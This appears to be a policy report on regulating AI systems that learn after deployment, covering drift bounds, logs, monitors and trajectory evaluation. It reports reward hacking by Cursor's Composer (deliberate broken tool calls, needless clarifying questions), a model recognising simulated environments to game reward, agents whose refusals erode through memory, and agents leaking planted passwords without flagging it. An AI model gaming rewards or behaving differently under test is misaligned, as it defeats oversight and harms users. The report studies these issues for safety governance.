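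### Aircraft that learn and cars that report

The AI Act leaves aircraft and road vehicles mainly to their own laws. Aviation regulators distinguish sharply between systems that have finished learning and systems that learn in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety calls the first kind learned AI and the second learning AI, and treats them as separate problems for safety assurance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that are frozen when the agency approves them and leaves out learning in operation.

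Under this approach, an airline could use a trained network that helps pilots identify a runway, and the network's maker could seek approval for a retrained version later. The approach would not cover the networks in NASA's experimental F-15, which adjusted their weights during flight. A fixed guard might eventually make such a system acceptable, but neither document describes an established way to get one approved.

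The line is useful because each approval refers to one known version, but it also means that regulators have postponed the harder problem. A frozen network can become outdated as airports and aircraft change, and its maker then needs a new approval.

Rules for automated driving rely more on reports from vehicles in use. In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the government doesn't approve each new version of the driving software. Since 2021, the road safety agency NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The EU requires approval before sale for fully automated vehicles, but also makes manufacturers report on safety during use. A United Nations regulation, which applies in Europe and many other countries, requires carmakers to check whether a software update affects anything the authorities approved.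 If it does, they have to go back to those authorities.

Reports from real roads can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but they are a poor way to check each update for rare harms. US traffic kills roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a new version has a lower death rate. At five million miles a week, this would take almost a year, and the company would probably have replaced the software many times by then. Less serious crashes are more common and give an earlier warning, but they may not have the same causes as fatal ones.

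### Plans cover only what their makers foresee

The main criticism of change plans is that they suit predictable changes, while learning is most useful when something unpredictable happens. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* observes that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate the changes they will need. The maker of the hospital's program could plan for another make of scanner, but hardly for a new disease that looks similar on a scan. If one appeared, the maker would need a new application just when an update was most urgent.

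The FDA keeps the list narrow because, before it approves a plan, it must decide whether the device would be safe and effective with each listed change. It can't do this for a change that nobody has described. It also believes that most changes to what a device is for would be difficult to assess in advance. If problems with a plan remain, the FDA may approve the device without it.

The FDA also has less direct control after approval, since it doesn't intend to review again whether changes made under the plan are adequate. Much then depends on whether the maker follows its own procedures. The agency warns that failing to follow them could seriously endanger patients, and it can refuse a plan from a company with a poor record of quality control.

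A maker could more easily defend a broader plan by offering stronger tests and monitoring with it, since under the guidance more comprehensive testing can support a wider set of changes. The hospital would again be limited by its number of diagnosed patients. Testing five makes of scanner separately, with 200 patients with the disease for each, would require 20 months of cases.

### Changes too small to trigger anything

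Rules based on versions or computing power fit gradual learning even less well. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that many AI rules treat a model as a finished product. Some, including parts of the AI Act, use the computing power spent on training to decide which models to regulate. That figure becomes a less reliable guide to what models can do if they learn from their users.

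The fine-tuning experiments described earlier support this concern. By a rough estimate, the harmless training that weakened Llama-3.1-8B's refusals took less than a millionth of the computing power used to train the model originally, which is below any plausible compute threshold.

Triggers based on test results can work better if developers compare each new version with the last one they fully evaluated. Suppose a developer promises a full evaluation whenever a model's score on a hacking test rises by ten points, and each update raises it by 0.1. The trigger never goes off if the developer compares each version with the one before, but it goes off after 100 updates, or about three weeks at one update every five hours, if the comparison is with the last fully evaluated version. The Code of Practice's wording about material changes could support using the last fully evaluated version, but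 it doesn't specify when a series of tiny updates counts as one deliberate change.

Learning from individual users adds another difficulty because there may be as many versions of a system as there are users. In an example from Wilf-Townsend, a developer takes care to prevent racial discrimination in a general-purpose model, and a software company adapts the model into a specialised tool for insurers. An insurance agent then unintentionally teaches the tool, through ordinary use, to discriminate against clients. The agent may not understand the change they caused, and the developer, who understands such models, no longer controls this one. It is unclear which of the three should be liable.

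Regulators could monitor each user's version continuously, but this might expose private conversations. They could instead regulate how developers allow their models to change, permitting some kinds of learning and forbidding others. This would be close to a change plan for a general-purpose model. The developer would have to describe in advance what the model may learn from millions of people, and have a way to stop it from learning anything else.

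## What has been proposed for general-purpose models and agents that learn in use?

Cursor already retrains an agent called Composer several times a day, much as it does its code-suggestion model, although researchers often discuss general-purpose models that learn from their users as a future problem. Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code in the company's programming tool, which became Grok Build in November 2026, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

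### From use to release in five hours

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a repeating cycle:

1. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from people's use of the current version and turns their responses into rewards.
2. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.
3. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
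4. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours. This speed also helps the training, which works best on data from the version being trained. Training on older data is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Holding back each version for a two-week evaluation would therefore make the learning worse as well as slower.

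The company measured the gains for Composer 1.5 by comparing versions on live users. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, still described the method in the present tense after the model reached version 2.5.

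### Two ways Composer cheated

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Composer did this in at least two ways. In one, it learned to make a broken tool call when it was likely to fail a task, because training originally discarded examples with broken calls and the failure therefore didn't count against it. The company fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

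Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Without a correction, it would have edited code far less often. The company noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users have work to finish and are less forgiving. This argument is good for problems that users can see, such as an agent that keeps asking questions, but much weaker for a security hole in code that otherwise works. A user who accepts that code is rewarding the model for it, and further training could make similar holes more common.

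The post doesn't mention any safety tests. The company may run some privately, but the published results don't show whether Composer's refusals or the security of its code have changed over hundreds of updates. The earlier evidence that refusals survive reinforcement learning came from tasks a computer can check, so it may not apply to Composer, which learns from people's reactions.

Bio-creep is also a risk, because the tests check each version for regressions from the previous one. If each version were 0.1 percentage points worse at something than the one before, the loss after a month, or about 144 versions, would be about 14 points.

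Tests in simulated environments can also mislead because a model may recognize the simulation and behave differently than it would in use. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model sometimes works out that it is in a fake environment and tries tricks to get a better reward. He was talking about training, but a model that can do this may also recognize a simulated test.

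### Agents that learn from harmless work

Most agents keep the same weights and change through their memory, skills and prompts. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave a programming agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B three rounds of practice at fixing real software bugs. The agent wrote notes on the strategies it had used. With these notes, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% without them, and the share of requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter of cases.

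The researchers also found problems with other kinds of learning. They let two small models train themselves for 200 steps, tested them every ten, and found that safety gradually declined. Agents that made and reused their own tools introduced possible vulnerabilities in more than 76% of cases.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memory. For example, a customer-service agent whose records link refunds with good ratings may start offering refunds that nobody asked for. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories of this kind, and leading models often repeated whatever had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the business. Because the researchers designed the histories to encourage this behavior, the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

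Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested seven models whose memories contained only harmless tasks. On three safety benchmarks, covering web browsing and simulated household robots, all seven carried out more harmful requests after gaining experience. On one of the browsing benchmarks, compliance with harmful requests rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

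A longer prompt can itself change how a model behaves, so the researchers also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the results on that browsing benchmark when memory kept growing during use.

| Model | Harmful requests carried out, no memory | With memory | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
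| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The extra length had little effect, so the content of the memories must have caused most of the rise. Zhao and colleagues read the cases where an agent had become unsafe and concluded that it had mainly learned from its memories to proceed with the task. For example, a harmless record of how to fill in a form contains nothing about when to stop.

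Some of the increase came from greater competence. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory mainly helped the agent produce correctly formatted commands, so it could finish harmful tasks it had previously failed. This still makes the agent more dangerous, but not necessarily more willing to do harm.

Adding memories of refusing harmful requests reduced the problem, but the agents then did worse on harmless tasks. The same trade-off appeared when researchers added refusals to fine-tuning data.

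### Separating memory from time

An agent may cause more trouble in its sixth month than in its first because its work has become more sensitive, even if its memory has no effect. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, found an example in the emails of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. The emails became more sensitive as the collapse approached, and violations built up both for an agent with memory and for one without.

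To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and gave each copy the same 40 test requests, without letting the tests add anything to the memory. They counted a violation only if the agent used something from its memory in an unsafe answer and answered the same request safely without the memory. For instance, an assistant in a simulated medical practice might answer one diabetic patient with details from another patient's records.

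Violations generally increased as memory grew. In the two simulated workplaces, violation rates reached about 30% to 50% for memory designs that searched the agent's whole history, but often stayed at 10% to 20% for a design that favoured recent material. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose requests that had already caused trouble in a trial run. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

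They also tested agents that work directly on a user's computer, using 20 programming tasks and planted passwords that the agent should never reveal. Adding unrelated, routine material to the memory increased leaks in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent ever pointed out the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the smallest increase. GPT-5.4 reached 10% on one platform and 30% on another, a difference of only four tasks.

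In the simulated workplaces, a monitor checked what the agent had retrieved before the agent wrote its answer, and caught 97% to 98% of violations. The published scores imply that about half of its alarms were false. The monitor could still be useful if an alarm triggers only a minor response, such as having the agent answer without its memory.

### How far may a model drift?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose CodeBot scenarios showed how an evaluation could become outdated, suggests several remedies. One is a drift bound, a measurable limit on how far a deployed model may move from the version that evaluators examined. Exceeding the limit would automatically trigger a new evaluation. The group doesn't specify how to measure the distance, and the obvious measure, how far the weights have moved, can be badly misleading.

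Suppose a tiny model calculates

b × max(0, a × x)

where x measures how harmful a request looks, and refuses if the result is above 0.9. With a = 1 and b = 1, it refuses a request with x = 1. Changing the weights to a = 10 and b = 0.1 moves them a distance of about 9, but the result is the same for every request. Changing only b, from 1 to 0.8, moves them a distance of 0.2, and the model now complies. The harmless change was 45 times as large as the harmful one.

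Large models have the same problem on a bigger scale. Imagine a refusal score that adds up a million terms, each of them a weight multiplied by an input of 1 or −1. The total is 800, and the model refuses if it is above zero. Changing every weight by 0.001 moves the model a distance of

√(1,000,000 × 0.001²) = 1

If the changes are random, they mostly cancel out, and the score typically changes by about 1. If they all push the score down, it falls by 1,000, to −200, and the model complies. Training is more like the second case because it adjusts the weights together to change particular outputs.

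*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* provides some evidence of this sensitivity in a real model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on a public set of instructions. After the model was trained on the examples that produced the largest adjustments, small further changes to its weights could make its safety collapse. Moving the weights the same distance might therefore be safe before an update but dangerous after it.

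A limit on how far an agent's weights can move is useless if the agent learns through memory. The weights had not changed at all in any of the agents that Zhao and colleagues tested.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) instead proposes measuring the memory by converting it and a trusted reference record into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and calculating the distance between them. The paper calls this a proxy. "Pay large invoices only after approval" and "Pay large invoices even without approval" have the same subject and share most of their words, so their embeddings could be close together, but an agent that followed the second rule could lose a lot of money.

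Comparing the old and new versions' answers is closer to what matters, but an average can hide important changes. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a model that stopped refusing harmful requests could still answer 99.99% of all requests exactly as before. The developer would have to check the answers to harmful requests separately, which amounts to running a safety test.

To justify a distance, a developer could make many updated copies of a model, measure how far each had moved and run the full safety tests on all of them. If every copy within a certain distance remained safe, that distance would be a reasonable trigger for retesting after similar updates. But in Cao and colleagues' experiment, changing only the random seed could greatly affect how often a model complied with harmful requests. Two such runs probably move the weights by similar amounts, so distance alone might not distinguish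 them. Certified regions avoid this problem, but so far they exist only for small networks or small parts of large ones.

### Logs of what the system learned

The Oxford group also proposes that developers keep detailed logs of what a model learned in use, to help investigators find out afterwards how its behaviour changed. A log wouldn't trigger an evaluation by itself.

For Composer, a useful log would link each version to its training data, rewards and test results. Nobody could read the billions of tokens behind a single version, but engineers could test saved versions to find the update after which a problem first appeared. With 144 versions from the past month, they could repeatedly test the middle version and narrow the search to the half containing the change. This would take about eight tests, provided the problem persisted once it appeared.

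An agent's memory is easier to read, but it can be hard to tell which entry caused a harmful action. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that several related memories often appear together, so an entry that looks suspicious may have played no part. The reliable method is to remove one entry at a time, rerun the task and see whether the action changes. This is practical after an incident, but too slow to do for every memory while a user waits. If two entries each cause the action independently, removing either one won't stop it, so investigators also have to try combinations, and twenty entries have more than a million of them.

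The order of the entries can also affect an agent's behaviour. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the agents' past interactions, most of the rise in violations remained, so their content was the main cause. But violations fell substantially for one design, which organises memories in a tree, so investigators would need the original order to reproduce that agent's behaviour.

Logs also create a privacy problem because much of what these systems learn comes from private conversations and code. Qi and colleagues recommend versioned logs with personal details removed. This protects users, but personal details were what leaked in the medical practice, so an investigator would need controlled access to them.

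### Keeping some parts fixed

Another proposal separates stable components, which contain the safe behaviour, from components that learn. Evaluators would examine the stable components thoroughly and re-examine them only if they changed. The learning components could change more freely, with lighter tests.

Agents with frozen weights and a growing memory already have this design, and the experiments show that it isn't enough. With the same weights, the agents refused less often when the prompt contained memories of completed tasks, because a fixed component can still behave differently when its inputs change.

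The separation works better when the stable part makes the final decision, as the guard that limits an agent's payments does. To decide on refusals, the stable part would have to assess each request without reading the memory. It could then miss a request that only the memory shows to be dangerous, for example when an earlier conversation reveals how the user plans to use the answer.

Separating the weights inside a single model is harder. The Oxford group suggests that developers may have to design models for this separation from the start, but it describes no experiment.

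### Certificates that can lapse at any time

Under continuous certification, regulators would see how a model behaves in real time instead of approving it once. The measurements could include refusal rates, dangerous capabilities and incidents, and a poor result could suspend the certificate or prompt a full evaluation. The Oxford group doesn't say which results should count or who would run the tests, and nothing in its proposal has been tried on a general-purpose model.

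The experiments on memory suggest how the testing could work. Each time evaluators saved a copy of the system, they would stop that copy from learning and run the same tests on it. The system couldn't learn from the evaluators' questions, as CodeBot might, unless the developer later trained it on them.

If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, testing a new version every five hours would produce a false alarm about every four days, so evaluators would need sequential tests like those described earlier. A regulator would also have to decide what happens to users while a certificate is suspended. If the developer can roll back to the last certified version, a false alarm causes little disruption.

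### Do the mechanisms behind refusal survive?

Researchers could check whether the internal mechanisms that produce refusals are still there, instead of testing the model's answers. The Oxford group compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected to its wheels. If researchers knew, say, the 50 internal features that implement refusal, software could check them after every update and trigger a full evaluation if any had changed markedly. The check might give a warning before the model's answers changed.

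Current methods mostly describe a model at one moment. After an update, researchers would have to recognise the same mechanism even if training had moved it or replaced it with one that worked equally well. The group calls this a research gap.

Cao and colleagues' probe comes close to testing the idea, with mixed results. It still detected harmful requests in models that had become much more likely to comply with them, so recognising harm seemed to do little to prevent compliance. A useful check would therefore have to cover every step from recognising a harmful request to refusing it.

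For agents, researchers would have to run the check with the memory loaded, because checking the weights alone would reveal no problem, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. In Qwen3-32B, they found that retrieved memories strongly influenced the output in every layer, while ordinary instructions of the same length had less influence in deeper layers. A check could look for memories with this kind of influence, though a memory that helps an agent do harmless work would probably have it too.

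### Testing where a learner is heading

All of these proposals examine a system as it is now. In 2026, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argued in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that evaluators should study how a learner's behaviour develops over time. Testing every update is impractical when each user's copy learns separately.

Before release, evaluators would run many copies of the system through long simulated histories, some with ordinary users and some with attackers. At intervals, they would pause the learning and measure what each copy could do and tended to do. The results would show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how easily.

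The same data would train a predictive monitor. The monitor would forecast a copy's later behaviour from its current state and upcoming inputs. A forecast of unsafe behaviour, or a loss of confidence in the forecasts, would trigger a circuit breaker that pauses the learning or rolls it back.

Simulated histories can reveal side effects that nobody would have predicted. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that started talking about goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "Nerdy" personality. But simulations would still miss rare failures. If none of 1,000 simulated users made a copy misbehave, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 users in a million, even if the simulated users were perfectly realistic.

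The researchers themselves raise two deeper difficulties. Learning may be chaotic, so tiny differences grow rapidly. If a difference doubles with every session, it becomes about a million times larger after 20 sessions, and no monitor could measure the starting point precisely enough to forecast much further. A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour. Every simulated copy might settle into a safe pattern while an unusual history leads a real copy into an unsafe one. No number of good histories can rule out an unsafe pattern, though a single bad one would show that it exists.

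They therefore recommend designing learners that are easier to predict. Under a contractive update rule, for instance, two slightly different copies become more alike when they receive the same experience. If the difference halves with each session, early errors in the forecast soon become negligible. But such a system also gradually loses the effects of its earlier experience, including the useful ones.

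Their paper contains no experiment, but others have tried the measuring part. Shao and colleagues and Al-Tawaha and colleagues both tested safety repeatedly as a system learned. Lin and colleagues, who found with trading agents that an agent's own tests predict its later results poorly, built a larger benchmark of 1,800 learning histories. Each agent could update its notes and skills up to five times. They froze the notes and skills before the first update and after each one, then tested the agent on episodes it couldn't learn from.

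In some histories, the agent practised one kind of market and then three unrelated ones. With a learning method called SkillOpt, its performance on the first kind fell by about 0.5 points more on average than a non-learning agent's. In the worst tenth of cases, the extra loss was 5.2 points. An evaluator who followed only a few copies could easily have missed those cases. The benchmark measures trading skill, so it doesn't show whether safety would decline as unevenly.

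The forecasting part has much less support. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one example, in which researchers predicted how a model's behaviour would shift within a single conversation. Predicting behaviour over months of use is much harder, particularly because the agent's own actions affect what it sees next. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) points out that developers also replace the model behind an agent's memory. A replacement could immediately make forecasts based on the old model useless.

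Developers can already apply a simpler version of the idea by limiting how much experience a system accumulates. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest stopping before the forecasts become unreliable. Even without forecasts, a developer could clear an agent's memory after a fixed number of sessions, or let it use only recent material, as in the memory design that stayed safest in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' tests. The agent would forget useful things along with harmful ones, and users would have to explain their preferences again.
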